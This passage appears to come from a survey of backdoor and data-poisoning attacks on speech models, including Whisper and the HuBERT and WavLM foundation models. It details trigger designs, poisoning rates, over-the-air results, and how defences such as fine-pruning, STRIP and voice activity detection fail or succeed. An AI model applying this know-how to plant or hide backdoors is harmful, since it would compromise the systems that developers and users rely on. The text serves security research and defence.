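The attacker in FlowMur has much less access. They can alter only recordings of the target word, they leave the labels correct, and they know nothing about the victim's model beyond its general purpose. To make up for this, they collect other speech, train a substitute model f on it and search for a trigger δ that minimises

Σ Σ L(f(Add(x, δ, τ) + w), t)

Here Add(x, δ, τ) is the recording x with the trigger starting at position τ, w is a random piece of background noise, and t is the target label. The sums run over the recordings and the possible starting positions, but in practice the search tries one random position per recording at each step. The method works because models trained on similar data tend to respond in similar ways. The trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time on one-second commands and 89% on the longer commands. Lan and colleagues poisoned 70%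 of the target word's clips, or about 7% of the training set in a ten-word task.

The trigger is a burst of meaningless noise rather than a familiar sound, so it has to be quiet to go unnoticed. Lan and colleagues set it 30 decibels below the speech, at a thousandth of the speech's energy. They then told 20 volunteers about backdoor attacks, played them clips and asked them to label each one clean, suspicious or unsure.

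| Clips | Judged clean |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 78.4% |
| FlowMur trigger, 40 decibels below the speech | 72% |
| FlowMur trigger, 30 decibels below | 68% |
| FlowMur trigger, 20 decibels below | 32% |
| Whistle, random position in training | 18% |
| Whistle, fixed position in training | 19.5% |

The whistle results suggest that people don't always ignore ordinary sounds. Nearly half of the answers for the whistles were "unsure", and about a third were "suspicious". Lan and colleagues suggest that listeners noticed the whistle because it was repeated in 20 of the 100 clips. The result is therefore most relevant to someone checking a training set by ear, since a person who hears one whistle from the street has much less reason to wonder about it.

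FlowMur's good result doesn't carry over to a live attack. In a live test, six people spoke commands while a phone one metre from the microphone played the trigger, and the attack succeeded more than 79% of the time for each of them. But the phone played the trigger at 55 decibels, about as loud as the speech, rather than 30 decibels below it. At 45 decibels, the success rate fell to 58%. Room noise also weakened the attack, which worked about 83% of the time in a laboratory and 64% in a restaurant when recorded commands were played from a metre away. In the restaurant, the model also misclassified more than a quarter of the commands that had no trigger.

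A recognisable sound was also easier to detect than FlowMur's noise. Lan and colleagues found that STRIP and fine-pruning worked against the whistle attacks but failed against FlowMur. Beatrix, which looks for a label whose examples form two distinct groups inside the model, detected the whistles in both datasets but FlowMur in only one, a collection of Persian football terms.

### Factory sounds that become commands

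All these attacks make a model choose the wrong item from a short list. A transcription model can write any sentence, so an attacker can use a sound to make it output a whole phrase. Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sound*, did this with the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, which has 39 million parameters.

Bartolini and colleagues imagine a laboratory that wants to steer a robotic vehicle by voice. It fine-tunes Whisper on downloaded recordings of spoken instructions, without knowing that an attacker has poisoned some of them. To build such a dataset, the researchers had seven people read 100 phrases each. With noisy copies added, the training set came to 1,700 recordings. In the poisoned ones, a sound such as a finger snap, a car horn, a forklift's reversing alarm or a hydraulic lift came directly before or after the speech, and the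 transcript contained an extra phrase such as "reboot" or "move forward and stop".

This design avoids much of the timing problem. The sound doesn't have to change a spoken word, so it can come in a pause or when nobody is speaking, and Whisper will still add the phrase.

With a poisoning rate of 5%, or 85 recordings, every sound had an average attack success rate of about 90% when it came before or after speech. The length of the phrase made no consistent difference, and the word error rate on clean speech changed by less than half a percentage point. Most of the sounds did about as well on their own, but the hydraulic lift reached barely 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that Whisper failed to distinguish it from the industrial background noise in the training set, some of which they had included without speech and with an empty transcript. If they are right, developers could weaken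 some triggers by adding similar speech-free recordings with empty transcripts to the training set. All the tests used audio files, so they don't measure how well the attack would work in a real factory.

Someone who sees an unexpected phrase in a transcript may not suspect an attack, because Whisper invents text even without a backdoor. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on sounds that contained no speech. The large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), often a filler word or a phrase typical of subtitles. Barański and colleagues reduce the problem by deleting the most common invented phrases from the finished transcript. Such a list would probably miss a backdoor that inserts an ordinary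 vehicle command such as "turn left".

### Removing everything that isn't speech

A better defence is to keep the trigger from reaching the model. A voice activity detector estimates whether each short piece of a recording contains speech. Bartolini and colleagues used one called Silero, which scores pieces of 32 or 64 milliseconds. They dropped every piece that scored below a threshold, joined the rest and passed it to Whisper. Turning the volume down before scoring helped, because the scores for other sounds fell while those for speech stayed about the same.

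The detector almost completely stopped the finger snap and the hydraulic lift. The horn and the alarms were harder to remove when they followed speech or people were talking in the background. In the worst case, a car horn after a sentence, the attack success rate dropped only from about 90% to about 60%. Silero considers earlier pieces of audio when it scores a new one, and Bartolini and colleagues think a long sentence may lead it to treat a sudden horn as more speech.

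The detector also removes some real speech. The word error rate on clean recordings was 1% without it, 4% with the settings that Bartolini and colleagues recommend, and 9.5% with the harshest settings. Processing took longer with the detector, but still less time than the recording lasted.

*You Are the Trigger* notes that the defence works because the trigger is unrelated to speech. The defence should do little against a bark that overlaps a word, since the detector would have to remove the word along with the bark.

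### A backdoor in a foundation model

Many developers now adapt a foundation model instead of training a speech model from scratch. The foundation model has already learned general features of sound from a large amount of audio, so they need only a small amount of labelled data for their task. In FAB, an attack by Yun and colleagues, the attacker downloads a clean foundation model, trains a backdoor into it and publishes the altered copy. Models adapted from that copy inherit the backdoor.

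The attacker doesn't know whether the model will be adapted to transcribe speech, identify speakers or detect emotions, so they can't aim for a particular label. FAB instead makes the adapted model fail, whatever its task. It could stop a voice-controlled system from working at a chosen moment, but it couldn't make the system carry out a chosen command.

Yun and colleagues set five requirements for the trigger.

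| Requirement | Meaning | How they tried to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically realisable | An ordinary loudspeaker can play it and an ordinary microphone can record it | No special step in training |
| Input-agnostic | It works whatever the person is saying | Mixed it into many different recordings |
| Sync-free | It works whenever it starts | Gave it a random starting point each time |
| Inconspicuous | It is a sound from daily life | Used a siren, a bark, a flute or an oboe |
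| Non-destructive | It has little effect on a clean model | Kept it at a tenth of the speech's power |

The last requirement ensures that the harm comes from the backdoor and not from the noise, because very loud music would ruin a transcript even if the model had no backdoor.

### One representation for everything

A foundation model turns each short frame of sound into a representation, a list of numbers that the adapted model uses for its task. FAB trains the model to produce nearly the same representation whenever the trigger is present. Its loss is

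L = κ · D(ô, v) + L(clean)

where ô is the representation of audio that contains the trigger, v is a fixed list made up entirely of ones, and D is the cosine distance, which measures how far apart two lists point. The constant κ sets the balance between the two goals, and Yun and colleagues chose 1,000.

Suppose representations had only two numbers, and "yes" gave (3, 1) and "no" gave (1, 3). The cosine distance between them is 0.4, and each is about 0.11 from v = (1, 1). If training turns both into (2, 2), their distance from v is zero. The representations then can't distinguish "yes" from "no", or one speaker from another, so performance drops on every task.

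The second part of the loss keeps the model useful on clean audio by continuing its original training. In that training, developers sort frames of sound into groups, hide parts of a recording and have the model predict which group each hidden frame belongs to. They often keep the groups private, so the attacker makes new ones by clustering the clean model's outputs. These worked about as well as the original groups. Yun and colleagues also adapted a simpler attack on text models, which only tries to keep the representations of clean inputs close to the original ones. In transcription, this attack raised the word error rate from 11.4% to 14.2% on clean speech, and only to 59.4% on speech with the trigger.

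The trigger's effect also depends on which layer the attacker changes. The models in these experiments have 12 main layers, and some adapted models use a weighted mixture of all of them. When Yun and colleagues changed the representation only at the last layer, the trigger ruined transcription, which used that layer alone. Speaker identification was still 74% accurate because it could rely on the earlier layers. Changing the fourth layer also disrupted every layer after it and damaged all the tasks.

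The attacker needs one pass through about 115 hours of unlabelled speech, which can be different from the original training data. The trigger still raised the word error rate to 81.6% with half as much speech, but to only 25.4% with a quarter as much.

### Nine tasks

Yun and colleagues backdoored two foundation models, HuBERT and WavLM, each with 95 million parameters, and adapted them to nine tasks. The table gives the results for HuBERT with a siren as the trigger. Lower numbers are better for the first four tasks, and higher numbers are better for the other five.

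| Task and measure | Clean model | Clean model, siren | Backdoored model | Backdoored model, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 11.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Recognising speech sounds, error rate | 5.6% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Verifying a speaker, equal error rate | 5.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Working out who spoke when, error rate | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |
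| Spotting keywords, accuracy | 95.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Recognising emotion, accuracy | 62.0% | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Classifying intent, accuracy | 98.1% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Identifying a speaker, accuracy | 81.9% | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Translating speech, BLEU score | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human translation.

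The siren severely impaired the backdoored model but had little effect on the clean one. WavLM gave similar results, and a bark, a flute and an oboe also raised HuBERT's word error rate to at least 96%. The backdoor is hardest to hide in speaker identification, where it lowered accuracy on audio without any trigger by five percentage points, and by almost 12 when the model had been trained to respond to a bark. A developer who adapted both the original model and the altered copy to this task might notice the difference, but few people would make that comparison unless they already suspected tampering.

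For the over-the-air test, the researchers played 204 speech recordings through one loudspeaker and the siren through another, with the microphone midway between them, one metre from each. The backdoored transcription model had a word error rate of 82.7%, compared with 24.8% for the clean model. When a single loudspeaker played both sounds, the rates were 80.7% and 25.1%. FAB worked over the air without the simulated distortion that Shi and colleagues used in training.

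These conditions were easier for the attack than the digital ones, because the siren was about as loud as the speech, whereas in the digital tests it had a tenth of the power. The siren also raised the clean model's word error rate, which was only 15.3% on the same speech without it. The sound level reached about 80 decibels during playback, so anyone present would have heard the siren. It is unclear whether they would have found it odd, because Yun and colleagues judged how unobtrusive their triggers were by the effect on a clean model and did not ask listeners. The whistle results from Lan and colleagues suggest that asking listeners would be worthwhile.

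A quieter siren may be enough to trigger the backdoor if the model is trained with it. In digital tests, a backdoor trained with the siren at a tenth of the speech's power raised the word error rate to only 53.7% when the siren was at a hundredth of the speech's power. Training with the fainter siren increased the error rate to 93.4%.

### Activation by accident

Everyday sounds such as barking dogs and passing sirens can activate a backdoor without an attacker having to play them, which Xin and colleagues count as an advantage for the attacker. They also warn that a common sound such as rain will activate the backdoor often, making it easier to discover than one triggered by a rarer sound such as thunder. In *Opportunistic Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Liu, Zhou and colleagues designed an attack around accidental activation, with a method for picking the background sound most likely to occur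 near the target. Lan and colleagues object that an attacker who relies on chance may have to wait a long time.

If an attacker wants to choose when a backdoor activates, an everyday sound can set it off too early. When the trigger is a dog's bark, for example, a dog may bark while the developers are testing the system, and they may see it fail. Yun and colleagues therefore trained a backdoor to respond to a beep followed by a bark, and measured the word error rate with each sound alone and with the two in either order.

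| Sound played | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Beep | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| Bark | 18.6% | 14.9% |
| Bark, then beep | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Beep, then bark | 14.2% | 81.9% |

Only the full sequence in the right order activated the backdoor. If beeps and barks each occurred by chance in one recording out of 100, independently of each other, both would occur in one out of 10,000, and in the right order in about one out of 20,000. The sequence was a weaker trigger than a single bark, with a word error rate of 81.9% instead of 96%. Defenders lose more than the attacker does, because playing a library of common sounds to a suspect model could expose a backdoor that responds to one bark but would be unlikely to produce the right sequence.

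### What it takes to remove FAB

Yun and colleagues tried three defences on the transcription model. Deleting a share of the audio frames before transcription did not help. The word error rate with the siren stayed above 98% at every setting, and the highest setting, which deleted 40% of frames, raised the rate on clean speech to 83.2%. Fine-pruning did better, but only when it removed so much of the model that it transcribed clean speech much worse. At a pruning rate of 60%, the word error rate with the siren fell from 98.4% to 37.3%, while the rate on clean speech rose from 11.4% to 23.4%.

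Extensive fine-tuning was the only defence that largely removed the backdoor. The normal adaptation used ten hours of labelled speech and 25,000 updates. Yun and colleagues instead ran 80,000 updates, each on four times as much data, and retrained all the model's weights. When they used at least 80 hours of labelled speech, the word error rate with the siren fell below 20%, not far from the clean model's 14.4%. Using 200 hours of speech instead of about 100 to insert the backdoor restored some of its effect against defenders with up to 60 hours, but not against those with much more.

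This retraining took about 12.8 times as long as normal adaptation. It also needs the large labelled dataset that a foundation model is supposed to make unnecessary. Of the nine tasks, only transcription had enough labelled data for it, and developers do not usually retrain the whole model for the other eight.

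## The echo of a room as the trigger

Echoes can distort a trigger played aloud so much that the backdoor no longer responds. TrojanRoom, an attack by Chen and colleagues, uses a room's echo as the trigger. When the attacker speaks in that room, the walls add the echo to every word, so the attacker doesn't need to play a trigger through a loudspeaker or time it to the speech.

In a pilot test, the researchers measured the room impulse response of a meeting room by playing a three-second tone that rose from 20 Hz to 20 kHz. They added this echo to 10% of the training recordings of a command recogniser and a speaker recogniser. Speech from a loudspeaker in the same room then activated the backdoors about 98% of the time. *Machine Learning in Acoustics* (2025) explains that such a measurement requires a loudspeaker and microphones, so an attacker could hardly take it unnoticed. TrojanRoom therefore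 estimates the echo from facts that a visitor could collect.

### From wall materials to reverberation time

The visitor notes the room's dimensions, the position of the voice system, a place to speak from and the materials of the walls, floor and ceiling. The materials help determine the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels, or to a millionth of its energy. Chen and colleagues calculate it with a formula from 1929 by Eyring, in *Reverberation Time in "Dead" Rooms*:

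RT60 = 24 · ln(10) · V / (−c · S · ln(1 − α))

V is the room's volume, S is the total area of its surfaces, c is the speed of sound (343 metres per second) and α is the average share of sound energy that the surfaces absorb. In metres and seconds, the constants combine to about 0.161.

Take a room that is 5 metres long, 4 metres wide and 2.5 metres high. Its volume is 50 cubic metres and its surfaces cover 85 square metres. If the carpet absorbs 25% of the sound that hits it, the ceiling 4% and the walls 6%, then

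α = (20 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.04 + 45 × 0.06) / 85 = 0.10

RT60 = 0.161 × 50 / (85 × 0.105) = 0.90 seconds

With a hard floor that absorbs only 5%, the reverberation time would be 1.74 seconds. An older formula by Sabine uses α in place of −ln(1 − α). It gives 0.95 seconds for the carpeted room, which is close, but Eyring found that it overestimates the time for rooms that absorb a lot of sound.

Chen and colleagues looked up the absorption of the closest material in a public database. Their estimates for five rooms were within 0.06 seconds of the measured times, which ranged from 0.56 to 1.97 seconds. However, the absorption values they list don't reproduce these estimates. For one room, the formula gives about 0.82 seconds instead of 1.23. The listed values are only for 1 kHz, so the researchers may also have used values for other frequencies.

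### Generating the echo

The reverberation time describes how quickly the echoes fade but not when each one arrives. To produce a full impulse response, Chen and colleagues trained a generative model on about 58,000 examples from two collections. One part of the model compresses an impulse response into a short list of numbers. A second part, the generator, rebuilds it from that list and ten other values: the room's three dimensions, the coordinates of the speaker and the voice system, and the reverberation time. A third part is trained to distinguish the rebuilt responses from the originals, which leads the generator to produce more realistic ones.

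After training, the attacker needs only the generator. They give it the ten facts and some random numbers. Different random numbers produce slightly different echoes for the same room. Chen and colleagues made 100 echoes for each room, with average errors in reverberation time of 0.05 to 0.10 seconds. Changing the three heights had little effect on the quality of the echoes, but the other facts mattered.

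### Why ordinary users do not set it off

Everyone who speaks in the room produces the echo, so if the echo alone activated the backdoor, the voice system would fail for all its users and someone would soon investigate. Chen and colleagues therefore tie the trigger to one source class, a word or speaker outside the set the system normally recognises.

Suppose a system knows ten commands, including "on" and "stop", and should label any other word "unknown". The attacker adds the synthetic echo to recordings of "hello" and labels them "on". The attacker also adds echoes from real rooms to recordings of the ten commands but keeps their correct labels. The model therefore has to associate "on" with the combination of "hello" and the synthetic echo, rather than with echoes in general, so a user who says "stop" in a room with that echo still gets "stop".

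The attacker poisons the data during augmentation, when developers already add artificial echoes to their recordings. An echo in a training clip is therefore not suspicious, but anyone who checked the labels would find a "hello" labelled "on" suspicious. The attacker also needs some control over how the other recordings are augmented, which is easier for an employee or the publisher of a dataset than for someone who contributes a few clips. The backdoor can survive later augmentation. When Wang and colleagues reproduced the attack, they added the trigger before a standard training process that included augmentation, and the attack success rate was 97.9%, though with a poisoning rate of 20%.

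### Tests in five rooms

Chen and colleagues attacked three command-recognition models and three speaker-recognition models, each on a smaller and a larger version of its task. The default poisoning rate was 10%. In each of the five rooms, they played recorded speech through a loudspeaker 1.5 metres from the microphone.

| Task | Average attack success rate, by model | Change in accuracy compared with a clean model |
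|---|---|---|
| 10 commands | 92.9–94.5% | −2.1 to −2.7 points |
| 35 commands | 93.5–98.5% | −0.5 to −2.2 points |
| 100 speakers | 97.4–100% | −1.0 to +1.5 points |
| 250 speakers | 100% | −1.7 to +1.4 points |

The attack needed a poisoning rate of at least 5% for speaker recognition and 6% for command recognition to work well. It worked more than five metres from the microphone. Moving closer made it less reliable because the direct sound drowned out the echoes. At the worst of 41 positions in one room, the success rate was 86% for speaker recognition and 63% for command recognition.

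The accuracy figures are less informative about ordinary users in the room. Chen and colleagues made the clean recordings with the loudspeaker only 20 centimetres from the microphone, so the recordings contained little echo. The paper gives no separate false-positive rate for other people speaking from across the room.

### Five other triggers in the same rooms

The researchers tested five other triggers over the air, and these failed for different reasons. A half-second audible tone left clean accuracy high but often failed to activate the backdoor after the room had distorted the tone. A 21 kHz tone also did poorly because most of these systems use only frequencies below 8 kHz, unlike the one Koffas and colleagues attacked.

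A burst of background noise at the start of each clip activated the backdoor well but noticeably lowered two models' accuracy on clean clips. Chen and colleagues think the noise disrupted how these models learn from the order of sounds.

The fourth trigger, based on the attack by Shi and colleagues, was a sound optimised together with the model. Its success rate ranged from 35% to 98%, whereas Shi and colleagues report an average above 99% both on files and over the air. The comparison may understate what the original attack can do, because the reproduction used a 0.2-second sound with obvious high-frequency noise, while Shi and colleagues designed theirs to resemble everyday sounds.

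The fifth trigger used echoes from random rooms instead of ones generated for the target room. It performed poorly, which suggests that the model learns the echo of a particular kind of room and that using the generator is worth the effort.

### What listeners noticed

Chen and colleagues measured how well the triggers were hidden in two ways. The first was mel cepstral distortion, which compares the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients of the original recording, m, with those of the altered one, m′:

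distortion = (10√2 / ln 10) · ‖m − m′‖

The constant is about 6.14, so two lists of coefficients at a distance of 1 differ by about 6.14 decibels. The second test was a listening study with 30 volunteers, who compared pairs of clean and triggered clips and rated the quality on a scale up to 5. The median rating was above 4 for the echo and between 2 and 3 for the other triggers. The volunteers then heard examples of poisoned clips and tried to pick out the 15 poisoned clips in a set of 20.

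| Trigger | Distortion, short commands | Distortion, longer speech | Triggered clips that listeners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room echo | 5.69 dB | 5.36 dB | 21.7% |
| Background noise | 6.20 dB | 5.54 dB | 86.7% |
| 21 kHz tone | 7.23 dB | 5.41 dB | 49.5% |
| Audible tone | 7.99 dB | 5.67 dB | 76.7% |
| Optimised sound | 13.91 dB | 12.71 dB | 74.4% |

The echo did best on both measures, but the two measures ranked the other triggers differently. Background noise had the second-lowest distortion on short commands, yet listeners flagged it most often. *Speech Editing* (2024) likewise warns that mel cepstral distortion correlates poorly with human perception. But *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025) points out that listener ratings are not comparable between papers, because the listeners and questions differ.

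Listeners flagged half of the clips with the 21 kHz tone, which people can't hear, and usually placed the trigger correctly at the end. They probably noticed a side effect, such as a click or the clip's extra length. The paper doesn't report how often listeners flagged clean clips, so the 21.7% for the echo could reflect some ability to hear the trigger or only guessing.

### When a person speaks

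TrojanRoom's main advantage is that a person can activate it by speaking, but the high success rates above come from loudspeakers. Chen and colleagues also asked five volunteers to speak from 1.5 metres away. Each gave 200 set commands and 50 longer utterances of their choice. The average success rate was 86–100% for speaker recognition but only 43–95% for commands, depending on the model and the person. They don't explain the gap between loudspeakers and live speech. One possible reason is that the loudspeaker played recordings from the datasets used to train the models, whereas the volunteers' voices were new.

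None of the volunteers' voices had been in the training data, so the backdoor in the speaker recognisers seems to respond to strangers in general, not just to one attacker's voice. If so, an innocent visitor could also activate it, which would make the backdoor easier to discover.

Live speech also gets past liveness detectors, which try to tell a person from a loudspeaker. *On the Role of Room Acoustics in Audio Presentation Attack Detection* (Gaubitch and Looney) describes one clue they can use, which is that live speech contains the echo of one room, while replayed speech contains the echoes of both the recording room and the playback room. A TrojanRoom attacker speaks live and so adds no second echo. Two detectors had equal error rates of 19% and 13% on a standard test of replayed speech, but 42% and 39% at separating the volunteers' triggered speech from their clean speech, where guessing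 would give 50%. All of the volunteers' speech was live, so even a perfect liveness detector would have accepted both kinds.

### Defences

Filtering did little to stop the attack because the echo affects the whole recording. When Chen and colleagues kept only frequencies from 0.5 to 3 kHz, the attack success rate stayed above 75% for command recognition and above 99% for speaker recognition. Lower sampling rates and fewer bits per sample weakened the attack, but they also reduced clean accuracy.

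Defences that examine the model or its training data also failed. Fine-pruning left the backdoor working until almost no neurons remained. Spectral signatures, set to discard the 15% of examples with the highest scores, caught 1.2% of the poisoned commands and 18.9% of the poisoned speaker recordings. Discarding 15% at random would have caught about 15% of each.

Neural Cleanse looks for a small sound that can be added to a recording. An echo transforms the recording instead, and the search for that transformation did not converge. A simplified search for added noise gave an anomaly score of 1.94, just below the threshold of 2. Because the backdoor affects only one source class, the defender also has to check every pair of source and target classes, which takes 90 searches for ten commands and 9,900 for 100 speakers.

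Echo cancellation is a more direct approach, and it weakened the attack. But it lowered accuracy on clean speech that also came from a distance, and it needs an echo-free copy of the speech, which a system processing live speech doesn't have.

The detector by Wang and colleagues has been more successful, with an equal error rate of 7.5% on TrojanRoom, compared with 30% for STRIP. Most of its success came from the half of the detector that applies mild changes, such as extra echo or noise, and checks whether the prediction changes. That half scored 94% on its own, while the half that mixes in other speech scored 58%, little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's dependence on one acoustic environment.

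### Knowing the room

The backdoor's dependence on a particular room's echo also limits the attacker. Chen and colleagues measured the echoes of ten rooms, in five pairs with similar dimensions and materials, and simulated speech in each. A backdoor made for one room of a pair worked in the other 37–69% of the time for command recognition and 42–92% for speaker recognition. In dissimilar rooms, the rate never exceeded 43% and was usually much lower.

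The attack also depends on the room's layout staying much the same. Adding or removing chairs made little difference, and people walking around lowered the success rate slightly, but rearranging the desks and chairs lowered it a lot. Chen and colleagues attribute this large drop to a change in the pattern of echoes. The drop is still somewhat puzzling, because the generator receives no information about furniture, so there is no obvious reason for it to match one layout better than another.

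*Gencho* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates a room's impulse response from five seconds of speech recorded there, for tasks such as dubbing. An attacker with a recording of a meeting might therefore not need to visit the room beforehand. In rooms not seen in training, the average error in reverberation time was 13.6%. *PromptReverb* (Vosoughi, Zang and colleagues, 2025) generates impulse responses from written descriptions, with an average error of 8.8%. Neither group tested its method on backdoors, and matching the reverberation time closely may not be enough. Gencho's estimates of the ratio of direct sound to echoes were off by about 4 decibels on average, and TrojanRoom already becomes less reliable when that ratio changes near the microphone.

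## Changes of pitch, timbre, rhythm and effects as triggers

Most of the triggers described so far are sounds added to speech, such as a tone or a dog's bark. An attacker can instead alter the speech itself, for example by raising its pitch, and train a model to respond to the alteration. If x is a clean recording, adding a sound produces x + ε, where ε is the same in every poisoned clip. Altering the speech produces S(x), where S is a fixed operation but its result depends on the speaker and the words. The poisoned clips therefore have no piece of waveform in common for a defender to find.

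### Guitar effects

In *Going in Style*, Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022) used digital electric-guitar effects as triggers. Their attack, JingleBack, combines the effects into six styles. A chorus adds a slightly delayed copy of the sound, and a phaser adds a copy with a changing set of frequencies removed. Raising the pitch by n semitones multiplies the frequencies by 2^(n/12), so a shift of ten semitones turns a 120 Hz voice into a 214 Hz one. To measure how much the effects reduced quality, the researchers asked 30 people to identify the words in 250 clips.

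| Style | Effects | Words identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clean recording | 95% |
| 0 | Pitch raised by ten semitones | 71% |
| 1 | Distortion | 80% |
| 2 | Chorus | 89% |
| 3 | Raised pitch, distortion and chorus | 45% |
| 4 | Chorus, distortion and reverberation | 86% |
| 5 | More volume, fewer low frequencies, phaser | 86% |

Koffas and colleagues altered up to 1% of the training clips in a 30-word version of Google Speech Commands and reached attack success rates of up to 96%. When they also changed the labels to "yes", altering 0.1% of the clips raised the success rate above 50% in some cases, including style 5 on both convolutional networks. When they altered only clips of "yes" and left the labels correct, only styles 3 and 5 worked. Listeners failed to identify more than half of the words in style 3, so style 5 was the better compromise. The backdoored models' scores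 on clean speech fell by 0.24 points on average, although the worst model lost almost five.

Models without a backdoor also misclassified about 70% of the altered clips in styles 0 and 3. An attacker who only wants to cause errors could therefore use these effects on a clean model, while a backdoor also lets the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives.

### A signal hidden under a raised voice

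A loud sound makes it harder to hear a quieter one at the same moment, an effect called masking. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses masking to hide part of a trigger. Its pitch attack raises the pitch of the whole recording by five semitones, finds the loudest 100 milliseconds and inserts a short high-pitched signal there. The loudest moment differs from clip to clip, so the signal has no fixed position.

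The researchers altered 1% of the clips in 10-word and 30-word versions of Google Speech Commands and relabelled those clips "left". On four networks, the attack success rate was between 90% and 97%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Both parts of the trigger, the raised pitch and the high-pitched signal, contribute to the attack. In the ten-word task, models trained and tested with only the raised pitch had success rates of 73–86%, though the rate never passed 39% with a shift of one semitone. When the researchers trained a model with both parts and then left out the high-pitched signal, the backdoor still worked on 65% of clips in the ten-word task and 71% in the 30-word task. A filter that removes the signal would therefore leave much of the attack working.

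### One voice for many speakers

Timbre is the quality that makes two voices sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch. In their second attack, Cai and colleagues used voice-conversion software to make the poisoned clips sound like one particular person. The words stay the same, and the model learns to output "left" for any clip in that voice. With 1% of the clips altered, the attack success rate was between 92% and 99.6%. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes a separate voice-conversion attack that succeeded 99.94% of the time at the same poisoning rate. *You Are the Trigger* uses a real person's unaltered voice instead.

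An attacker can put several of these backdoors into one model, each linking a different voice to a different word. If two of the voices are similar, the model receives nearly identical examples with different labels. Cai and colleagues therefore compute a speaker embedding for each candidate voice, a list of numbers that is similar across recordings of the same person. They pick the two voices farthest apart, then keep adding the voice farthest from those already chosen. With three backdoors in one model, this raised the success rate from 88–92% to 93–98%. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) also studies ways to put several backdoors of this kind into one model.

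Voice conversion leaves small traces in a recording, so a model might learn to detect the software rather than the voice. The test with three backdoors suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because the model distinguished three voices produced by the same software.

### Faster and slower speech

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, argue that software can detect changes of pitch and timbre, so they change the rhythm instead. They isolate the speech in a recording, turn it into a spectrogram and change the number of frames:

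| Version | Frames |
|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Stretched to twice the length | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 |
| Squeezed to half the length | 1+2, 3+4, 5+6 |

Each merged frame is a weighted average, 40% of the first frame and 60% of the second. A neural network called a vocoder then turns the spectrogram back into sound, and padding both ends with silence restores the clip's original length.

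The researchers attacked models that recognise ten commands from Google Speech Commands and models that recognise emotions from two emotional speech datasets, ESD and IEMOCAP. With 150 to 300 poisoned clips, the attack success rate was 97% to 99.97%, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 1.6 points. Their figures for the poisoning rate are slightly inconsistent, but for the commands it was probably 1% or less.

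Slight changes were harder to learn as triggers. With 50 poisoned clips, stretching speech to 1.5 times its length activated the backdoor 87% of the time, but stretching it to 1.2 times did so only 11% of the time. With 200 clips, the smaller stretch also reached 87%.

The models may have learned cues besides rhythm, because the poisoned clips had also passed through a vocoder and had artificial silence at both ends. Yao and colleagues did not test clips with these features and a normal rhythm. The weak result for the 1.2-times stretch suggests that rhythm does matter, since those clips had the same vocoder processing and silence.

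### Sad and neutral voices

Prosody is the pattern of pitch, loudness, speed and pauses that helps convey emotion. Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) used it as a trigger in *EmoBack* to attack speaker identification. They imagine that police software monitors calls for known suspects, and a suspect speaks in the trigger emotion so that the software identifies them as someone else.

EmoBack changes the speaker labels on recordings that already have emotion labels, without altering any audio. If sadness is the trigger, the attacker deletes the target speaker's own sad clips and relabels everyone else's sad clips as the target speaker's. The attacker then deletes some of the relabeled clips to reach the intended poisoning rate.

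Schoof and colleagues used the English and Chinese parts of ESD, each with ten speakers, five emotions and 17,500 clips. The table shows how the attack success rate varied by emotion and target speaker at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Network | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| X-vector, 4.6 million parameters | 52–76% | 56–89% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, 20.4 million parameters | 82–95% | 86–99% |

Neutral and sad voices generally worked best as triggers on ESD, while happy and surprised voices worked worst. The attack was less successful on RAVDESS, a smaller collection with 24 actors and 1,440 spoken clips, where anger and fear worked best. Halving the poisoning rate to 5% lowered the success rate, in one case to 45%. Clean accuracy was at least 86.4% throughout.

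This attacker needs a lot of control over the dataset, because the attack leaves no correctly labelled clips in the trigger emotion. Someone who contributes only a few recordings couldn't achieve that. The best result, 98.9%, came from the least practical trigger, a neutral voice. Most people speak neutrally much of the time, so the software would constantly mistake them for the target speaker. Schoof and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on the other emotions, so it doesn't reveal this problem.

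### Phase and group delay

Speech is a sum of many pure tones. Each tone has a frequency, a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which is its position within its cycle at a given moment. Suppose a sound consists of equally strong tones at 100 and 200 Hz. Shifting the 200 Hz tone by half a cycle changes the shape of the combined wave but not the strength of either tone.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBACK*, turned changes of phase into a trigger. They process each poisoned recording with an all-pass filter, which changes the phases but not the magnitudes:

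A(z) = (r² − cz⁻¹ + z⁻²) / (1 − cz⁻¹ + r²z⁻²), with c = 2r cos ω₀

Here z = e^(iω) represents a tone of frequency ω, ω₀ is the frequency where the filter acts most strongly, and r, between 0 and 1, controls how narrow the affected band is. The numerator has the denominator's coefficients in reverse order, so it equals z⁻² times the complex conjugate of the denominator. A complex number and its conjugate have the same magnitude, and z⁻² has magnitude 1, so the numerator and denominator have equal magnitude. The filter therefore leaves the magnitude of every tone unchanged.

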